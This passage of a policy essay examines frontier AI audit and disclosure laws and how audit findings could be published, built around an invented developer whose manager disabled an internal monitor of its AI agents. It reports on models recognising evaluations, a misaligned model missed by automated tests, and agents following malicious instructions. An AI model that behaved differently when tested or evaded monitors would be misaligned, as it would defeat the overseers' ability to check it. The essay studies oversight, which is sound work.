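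The industry argues that a company can follow one national standard more easily than dozens of state ones. Schruers's association has estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. The figure also covers all state AI laws, so it is of almost no use for estimating the cost of auditing a handful of very large developers. The three state laws are similar enough that Latham & Watkins expected existing compliance programs to need only modest changes for Illinois, apart from the audit.

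Supporters' better argument is that current federal oversight is weak. MLex reported that Trahan called it "ad hoc, opaque and blunt". Her bill would in one respect give states more information than Illinois gave itself, because state attorneys general could choose to receive verifiers' reports. The bill is unclear about whether they would get complete reports, since one provision grants them the reports and another grants only redacted copies.

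Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the override and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. Whistleblower reports also matter for publication, because an employee may be the only person willing to reveal that a company misled its auditor.

A June discussion draft would have limited the override to three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, was still criticizing that version in December, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced has no time limit, so his objection applies even more strongly to it.

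Trahan has since changed her position. On November 19 she released a summary of a new version that would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also add audit and disclosure requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, the subject of METR's November report on Anthropic. Trahan had not released the full text by late November.

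Under the new version, someone would have to decide which state laws are more protective. Illinois would have a weak case that its audit rules are, since the introduced federal bill has higher fines, better access for auditors and an unredacted copy for the government. But Illinois's protection for whistleblowers is stronger than anything in that bill.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Fiefia was not confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. Keith reported that Alan Butler, who heads a privacy group, did not expect one by then either.

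### Disclosure without a compulsory audit

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a framework and to release a report with each new frontier model. Developers must describe how they use outside evaluators, but neither law requires them to hire one. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Outsiders can use these disclosures to compare a company's promises with its visible conduct, but the laws don't require anyone with inside access to check whether the company keeps them.

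Proposals to require audits had failed twice in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required them, and the drafters of SB 53 removed an audit requirement shortly before the legislature passed the bill in 2025. Illinois lawmakers were therefore adding back a requirement that developers had avoided in California, where most of them are based.

The European Union collects more information, but most of it goes only to officials. The AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to meet them. A developer that follows the code gives the European Commission's AI Office its safety framework and a detailed report on each such model. It must use independent evaluators unless it cannot find qualified ones or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. It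 publishes summaries of the framework and reports only where the public needs them to assess or reduce the risks, and may leave out sensitive commercial information. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

| | Who checks | What the public gets | What the government gets | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Auditor hired by the developer | Redacted audit report | The same redacted report | $1 million, then $3 million |
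| FRONTIER Act | Auditor, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers | Redacted reports from both | Full reports | $1 million per day |
| California | No compulsory auditor | The developer's own framework and reports | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks | $1 million |
| New York | No compulsory auditor | The developer's own framework and reports | Incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million |
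| EU | The developer, often with outside evaluators | Summaries where necessary | Full framework and model reports | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026. Like a bank supervisor, it has strong powers and a great deal of confidential information. If it fails to act on a warning, as the Federal Reserve did at Silicon Valley Bank, few outsiders will know about the warning. In Illinois, by contrast, the public will see almost as much as officials do, but the officials have very little power to act.

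In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including assessments that a developer, an outside body or a regulator could carry out. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government chose to rely mainly on existing laws instead.

### Testing by governments

Government scientists do not depend on a developer for their next contract, and they may have security clearances that private evaluators lack. But they still need access to the model, and a government has its own reasons for keeping results secret.

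On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to develop a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and the order rules out any licensing requirement. The administration has declined to release the framework's details, so outsiders can't tell what a model has to pass or whether a particular model passed. By the standards of the earlier cases, this is confidential supervision, further weakened because companies may decline to take part.

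Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill in November that would make testing compulsory. The National Security Agency would have 30 days to examine a model, which could be extended by another 30, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. The bill would give the government much more power over releases, but an intelligence agency is unlikely to publish much of what it finds.

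The US government has been more open about foreign models. In September 2025, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The evaluation found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. The center could download the models, so it didn't need DeepSeek's permission. The government also had a political reason to publicize a rival's weaknesses.

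Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, publishes more, but it also depends on voluntary access, which companies have not always granted. Leading developers agreed at a summit in November 2023 that governments should test new models before release, but Politico reported the following April that most of them had not yet let the institute do so. Access later improved, and in late 2024 the British institute and its American counterpart published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

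The institute does not always name the companies it has tested. In May 2024 it published results for five models identified only by colors. Readers could learn that the models' safeguards were easy to defeat but not which companies had made them, so the results put no pressure on any particular developer. The institute also does not regulate developers or certify models as safe. Its reports are useful mainly as evidence of what models can do, and a developer that dislikes them can stop giving the institute early access to its models.

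### Challenges based on free speech

Companies can also challenge disclosure laws in court. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. Courts usually let the government require companies to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about a product, but they are far more skeptical when it requires a company to express an opinion.

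The most important recent case is *X Corp. v. Bonta*. A California law required large social media companies to report to the state on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and the state would publish the reports. X sued, and in September 2024 a federal appeals court held that these requirements were probably unconstitutional because they made companies take positions on controversial subjects. The court did not accept that calling a law a transparency measure was enough to make it constitutional. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

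A month before the X decision, the same court blocked a California requirement that online companies assess how their services might harm children. Companies would have given those assessments only to the state, on request. Keeping a report confidential therefore doesn't necessarily protect a law from this objection.

An older case more closely resembles a compulsory audit report. The financial reform law that put mine safety records into company reports also covered minerals that fund armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The SEC required some companies to state that their products had not been found to be "conflict free". A federal appeals court struck down that requirement in 2014 and again in 2015 because it made companies condemn themselves in the government's words.

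A challenge to the Illinois law would probably be strongest against the framework, because a developer has to give its own views on which risks could be catastrophic and how to handle them. The audit report seems easier to defend, because the auditor writes it and whether a company ran a promised test is a fact. But an auditor's view that senior staff lack authority is closer to an opinion, and the company must still publish it on its own website. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would be more open to challenge, because whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk is both a matter of opinion and highly controversial.

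In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over a law that requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. The company argued that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued.

The federal government also opposes state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge them. It also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might violate the First Amendment by making AI developers disclose information. Illinois enacted SB 315 despite the administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

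A lawsuit can weaken a rule before a court decides the case. xAI and the Justice Department each sued over Colorado's 2024 law on AI systems that make important decisions about people. In May 2026, before a court had ruled on either suit, the state replaced the law with one based mainly on giving notice. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Illinois's first audits are more than a year away, so opponents have time to try the same approach there.

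## How the results of a frontier AI audit could be published

The Illinois law requires audit reports on frontier AI developers but leaves open many details that affect how much readers learn from them. As an illustration, suppose a developer called Larkfield has promised in its frontier AI framework that an automated monitor will check everything its AI agents do inside the company. An auditor compares the monitor's logs with Larkfield's records of computing use and finds that from March to June, the monitor skipped one research group's agents, which did 38% of all the agents' work. Internal messages show that a manager turned the monitor off because it slowed experiments. The auditor finds no sign of harm, but Larkfield kept few records of what those agents did.

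*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in March 2026 in which one METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring. The employee found several weaknesses the company had not known about, and Anthropic fixed one of them within a day.

### From private draft to follow-up

If Larkfield and its auditor had agreed on fair terms in advance, the finding might pass through these stages:

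1. The auditor sends the full draft to Larkfield's head of safety, with the evidence.
2. Larkfield has ten days to correct facts. It shows that the auditor counted some test runs twice, so the figure falls from 38% to 31%. It also argues that "everything" in the framework meant only agents with internet access. The auditor rejects this, because the framework contains no such limit, and records the disagreement in the report.
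3. Larkfield asks for three redactions. The first is the setting that turned the monitor off, which could help someone evade it, so the auditor agrees to withhold it for now. The second is the 31% figure, which might help rivals estimate the research group's computing power. They settle on "more than a quarter". The third is the manager's reason, which is only embarrassing, so it stays.
4. The auditor publishes the report and states that the redactions do not affect its conclusion.
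5. Larkfield publishes a reply. It has turned the monitor back on and will require two people to approve any future exception. It declines to keep agents' records for a full year, and explains why.
6. Three months later the auditor checks the repairs. The monitor covers the research group again, but the two-person rule is not yet in force. The next report includes both facts, along with the setting it had withheld, which no longer works.

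The second stage is the easiest to abuse. Larkfield can use the meeting to correct a double count, which makes the report more accurate, or to argue for softer wording, such as "did not fully meet" instead of "did not meet". Readers of American audit inspection reports cannot tell which changes a firm obtained this way. A short list of the important changes made after the company saw the draft would fix most of this problem. METR has already gone further by publishing its reviews of both versions of an Anthropic report.

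### What readers would learn under other rules

The same evidence could lead to very different public texts.

| Larkfield's power over the text | What the public might read |
|---|---|
| It can veto the report | "An auditor reviewed Larkfield's internal monitoring this summer," or nothing |
| It can redact any non-public information | "Larkfield did not meet its commitment on monitoring. [Details removed]" |
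| It can redact only narrow categories | "For four months Larkfield did not monitor more than a quarter of its agents' work. A manager had turned the monitor off to speed up experiments." |
| It writes the summary itself | "An independent audit confirmed that our monitor covers most agent activity and suggested ways to extend it." |

The company's own summary may be the worst of these for the public, because it would reassure readers even though every word of it is true. With broad redaction, readers at least learn that Larkfield broke a promise and that someone removed the details.

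A company's veto over publication hides less if the company must still disclose that a review took place. A reader who knows that Larkfield publishes favorable reports could guess why this one is missing. But few customers keep track of missing reports, and many would take the disclosure itself as a good sign.

### Four levels of disclosure

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research institute GovAI, distinguish four levels of public disclosure:

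- no information about the review
- a statement that it occurred, with the developer's name, the purpose and the dates
- a summary report, with the main findings, recommendations, access and limitations, but little of the evidence
- a detailed report, which adds the methods, the evidence and the reasoning

With each level, the public can judge more of the audit's results and the developer has more to worry about. A contract for either kind of report could also contain an "exit clause" that lets the developer block publication. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that such a clause might persuade more companies to take part, but if a report were bad, the public might learn only that the review occurred.

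They recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact narrow categories of sensitive information, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavorable. The evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether any redactions matter to its conclusions. The developer would then publish which recommendations it accepts, why it rejects the others, and a plan and timetable for carrying out those it accepts, followed by progress updates.

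If an auditor examined each calendar year and reported the following March, the public would learn about Larkfield's lapse a year after it began. With quarterly reports, the public could learn about it while the monitor was still off. However, a small number of qualified evaluators would then spend much of their time writing and negotiating reports.

Some findings should not wait even three months. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to report their findings to a named senior employee who is formally responsible for responding. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As a later step, they propose reporting the most serious unresolved problems to a government body, though they expect this to be hard to arrange while assessments are voluntary. Larkfield's board should hear about the monitor at once, especially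 if the manager who turned it off reports to the head of safety.

### How much a clean report proves

If the auditor had not found the lapse, the public would have read a favorable report. Its reliability would depend on how thoroughly the auditor had looked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) so that readers can tell how thorough an audit was. The last column of the table below applies the levels to the invented case.

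| Level | Time | What the auditor relies on | Would it reveal Larkfield's lapse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, some internal information, the company's written statements | Probably not |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more | Deeper access, records of decisions and computing use, staff interviews | Probably |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and the right to examine any system or decision | Very likely, and soon |
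| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams, tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections | Very likely, even if Larkfield tried to hide it |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered the top two levels not yet feasible. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

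The assurance level should appear next to the conclusion, where a busy reader will see it. A conclusion of "We found no problems" at AAL-1 is almost no evidence about whether a company monitors its own agents.

Brundage and colleagues also argue that transparency alone cannot justify trust in frontier developers, because many important details are legitimately confidential and require expertise to interpret. Larkfield, for example, could have published every alert its monitor raised, and outsiders still would not have known about the agents the monitor did not cover.

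Publication is still necessary, but they found that public reporting on outside assessments was "sparse and inconsistent" as of December 2025. Developers often left out the methods and sometimes did not even name the evaluator. METR's reports in 2026 were much fuller but covered only a few companies.

The two papers differ on who should write the public version, even though four people co-wrote both. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the board, senior executives and in some cases regulators. The company could then publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. An honest auditor would refuse to sign Larkfield's cheerful version but might accept "the audit identified a gap in monitoring, which we have closed", and readers would not learn that a manager had created the gap on purpose. Charnock and colleagues would have the auditor write the public version,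 which is better because the auditor does not have to bargain over the company's wording.

*Frontier AI Auditing* has some co-authors who work for METR, Apollo Research and other organizations that would gain from more demand for audits. That is a reason to be careful with its estimates of the benefits, but it does little to weaken its criticism of current reporting.

### Findings that would help attackers

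A detailed account of a weakness can help criminals exploit it. Software researchers have faced this problem for decades, and they usually tell the maker first and publish the details later. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted a policy in 2021 of giving the maker 90 days to repair a flaw. If the maker repairs it in time, the team generally waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the update. If the maker misses the deadline, the team usually publishes the details anyway. In 2025 the team began a trial of announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which company and product it affected and when the deadline would expire.

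That trial is a good model for AI audits because it separates announcing a problem from publishing the instructions for exploiting it. The auditor could announce immediately that Larkfield broke its promise, but withhold the setting until Larkfield had replaced it or the deadline had passed. Under the 12-month rule for American audit firms, by contrast, the criticism itself stays secret while the firm fixes the problem.

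A company can often repair faulty software in days, but it may have no reliable repair for a model that has learned to deceive its monitors, so publishing the details after 90 days could do real harm. Developers also train models on public text, so a precise description of how an agent escaped detection could end up in the training data of later models. If a problem has no known repair, the auditor should probably be able to delay publication further, as long as it announces the delay and a new publication date.

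### A referee for redactions

Trade secrets are harder to handle because the secret can itself be the evidence, as in METR's November report on Anthropic. Delaying publication does not help much if the information stays valuable for years.

An opinion piece in the Indian newspaper Financial Express suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise could decide what to withhold where disclosure could enable harm. The public record would still show the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for each redaction and whether there was any important disagreement. Brundage and colleagues propose arbitration for disputes over redactions until a standard-setting body exists that could settle them. The FRONTIER Act would give a federal official a similar role.

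A referee could side with the company or the auditor, or propose a compromise. In the dispute over the 31% figure, the referee might suggest a range, as Larkfield and the auditor did, or let the auditor compare the figure with an earlier one without printing either. To prevent delay, the company and the auditor could choose the referee before the audit begins and give them two weeks to decide. If the referee missed the deadline, the report would come out with the disputed passage marked.

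The main weakness is that a referee can rule only on the auditor's written findings, which can cover only what the auditor has seen. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, recognizes that protocols are needed for sharing findings while protecting proprietary information, but it advises giving outside assessors "only the minimum information necessary". Larkfield could have cited that advice to withhold the computing records that revealed the lapse.

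### Companies that would rather not take part

While audits remain voluntary, developers who see a harsh report about another company may refuse to be audited. Charnock and colleagues worry that voluntary assessments expose well-intentioned companies to legal and reputational risks while protecting those that stay out. Larkfield would have to explain a published violation, while a rival that monitored nothing would have no violations on record.

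Letting companies veto reports would keep them in the program, but it would remove the reports that make the program useful. A right to correct errors and publish a reply is a better incentive to take part. Charnock and colleagues add that a developer can improve its reputation by accepting scrutiny and showing how it responds. That seems plausible for a company that can quickly fix the problems an audit finds, but less so for one that can't.

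Government purchasing could put pressure on companies that opt out of audits. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits before they buy AI for areas such as health and defense, but accept that procurement rules alone will probably not be enough. Such rules would not affect a developer that sells nothing to the government, and only a law can oblige the least willing company to take part.

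### Grades and passing scores

A grade would let readers quickly compare Larkfield with its rivals. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could use a standard rating system where their assessments are similar enough in scope and methods, but assessments are rarely that similar now. The Frontier Model Forum notes that evaluators design their studies differently because the field lacks technical standards, which makes results hard to compare.

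An AI auditor who hopes to be hired again would also have at least as much reason to round up grades as a restaurant inspector. To reduce this incentive, the audit report could drop the overall grade and state whether each promise was met, partly met, not met, or not examined. A second auditor could repeat a random sample of the work, as engineers did in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues propose similar checks, including measuring whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

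Passing scores on tests of a model's behavior can also be unreliable because models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3 in which the share of cases where the model mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. They also describe a model that Anthropic called "Hacker-Opus". Automated alignment tests did not detect its severe misalignment, but it was strongly inclined to join in a simulated version of the attack on Hugging Face. Publishing only the test results would have made the model look much safer than it was.

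Evaluators can reduce the risk that a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test by examining versions saved during training and reviewing what the model does in real use. When they publish a pass, they should also report how often the model showed signs of recognizing the test. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to include the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change.

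Larkfield's lapse would be easier to establish, because auditors could tell from the logs whether the monitor was running, without knowing what the model was thinking. This is a good reason for audit reports to give priority to what the company did over judgments about a model's character, which are more interesting but much less certain.

### What companies did after outsiders rated them

Outsiders have publicly rated AI developers since 2023. The raters work mostly from public documents and what the companies choose to tell them, so these ratings are not audits. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) notes that all such scorecards lack information about companies' internal practices. But the ratings offer some evidence on whether developers respond to public criticism.

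The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much companies disclose about their models, has the longest record. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, and that every company assessed in both rounds published something new. In 2025 the average fell to about 41, as Meta's score dropped by 29 points and Mistral's by 37.

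Both changes are partly due to the method. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, which made new disclosures easy, and in 2025 they changed many of the questions and added new companies. However, some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. The early gains show that direct requests and a published score can get companies to disclose information, but companies did not feel bound to keep disclosing it.

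The five big developers in the Frontier Model Forum all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, publishing audit results may improve the worst performers more than the best.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more of what a safety audit would examine. In July a panel of seven experts graded nine companies. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute campaigns against the risks of advanced AI, and its panel includes prominent critics of the industry. Mistral told Axios that the method penalizes companies that let anyone download their models (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

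Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. As evidence, he said that five of the nine had answered it, after almost no interest at first. That is a weak sign of influence, because answering a survey takes little effort and the index gives credit for it. Participation had also stopped growing. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) had already reported five participants in December 2025.

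Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's index after publishing a more detailed safety framework. The rating may have encouraged this, but the institute notes that legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were also approaching. While they were being graded, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped promises to pause development at dangerous thresholds, and Anthropic kept its C+ and first place. A rating that mostly compares companies with one another puts little pressure on them when they all weaken their commitments at the same time.

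The third rating, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), measures the promises themselves. It scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched its best peer on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

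Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification, and that many were too vague to check. Companies wrote that they "may consider" an action or would take it "as appropriate". An auditor can find Larkfield in violation only if Larkfield has made a definite promise. After one embarrassing report, its lawyers might change "everything our agents do" to "agent activity, as appropriate", and the next auditor would find no violation. Auditors should therefore list in each report the changes to the framework since the previous report, and identify which of them weakened a promise.

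### Who would act on a bad report

Business customers are the most obvious readers, because they can move to another developer. The three highest scorers on the 2025 transparency index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Their customers may have demanded the information they disclosed, although these companies also differ from the large consumer brands in other ways. Existing ratings are of limited use to customers. The trade publication eWeek, in *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), warned that the scores "are not certifications" of how safely a model performs. A report on Larkfield's internal agents could have the same problem unless the auditor explained what the findings meant for customers, such as whether the unmonitored agents could reach their data.

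Some insurers have started to exclude AI harms from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues argue that audits would give them the information they need to offer cover. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, make the same argument about catastrophic risks, on which they say insurers have no trusted independent source of information. Freedman runs Fathom, an organization that promotes licensed verifiers. The argument is more convincing for ordinary losses, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, than for catastrophes, because no insurer could pay for the worst outcomes. An insurer that covers only the customer's use of a product also may not care how Larkfield monitors its own research.

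Investors would probably pay most attention when a developer was preparing to list its shares, as Anthropic was in November 2026. American law lets investors sue if the document a company files to sell its shares contains an important false or misleading statement. If Larkfield had told investors that it monitored all its agents, the audit finding would become evidence in a lawsuit, so Larkfield's lawyers would have a strong reason to check the promise before repeating it. This pressure works even if investors care only about money. But it gives Larkfield no reason to monitor its agents if the company openly admits that it doesn't, because it concerns only the accuracy of what Larkfield tells investors.

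Staff may have more influence than any of these groups. Frontier developers compete for a small number of researchers, who can easily find work elsewhere. Stelling and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that companies respond to public evaluations particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. Matthew Johnson's study of workplace safety also found the strongest effects where workers had bargaining power. People in the research group already knew the monitor was off, but Larkfield's other employees might learn it from the report, and some of them joined because they believed the company's promises.

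Wan and colleagues report that legislators drew on an outside rating, the 2023 transparency index, for the transparency rules of the EU's AI Act and a bill in Congress. An audit report would be more useful to them because it could show that a company had broken a specific promise. California can fine a large developer for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A well-documented case like Larkfield's would let the state test that question in court, and would show legislators whether the fine was large enough to matter.
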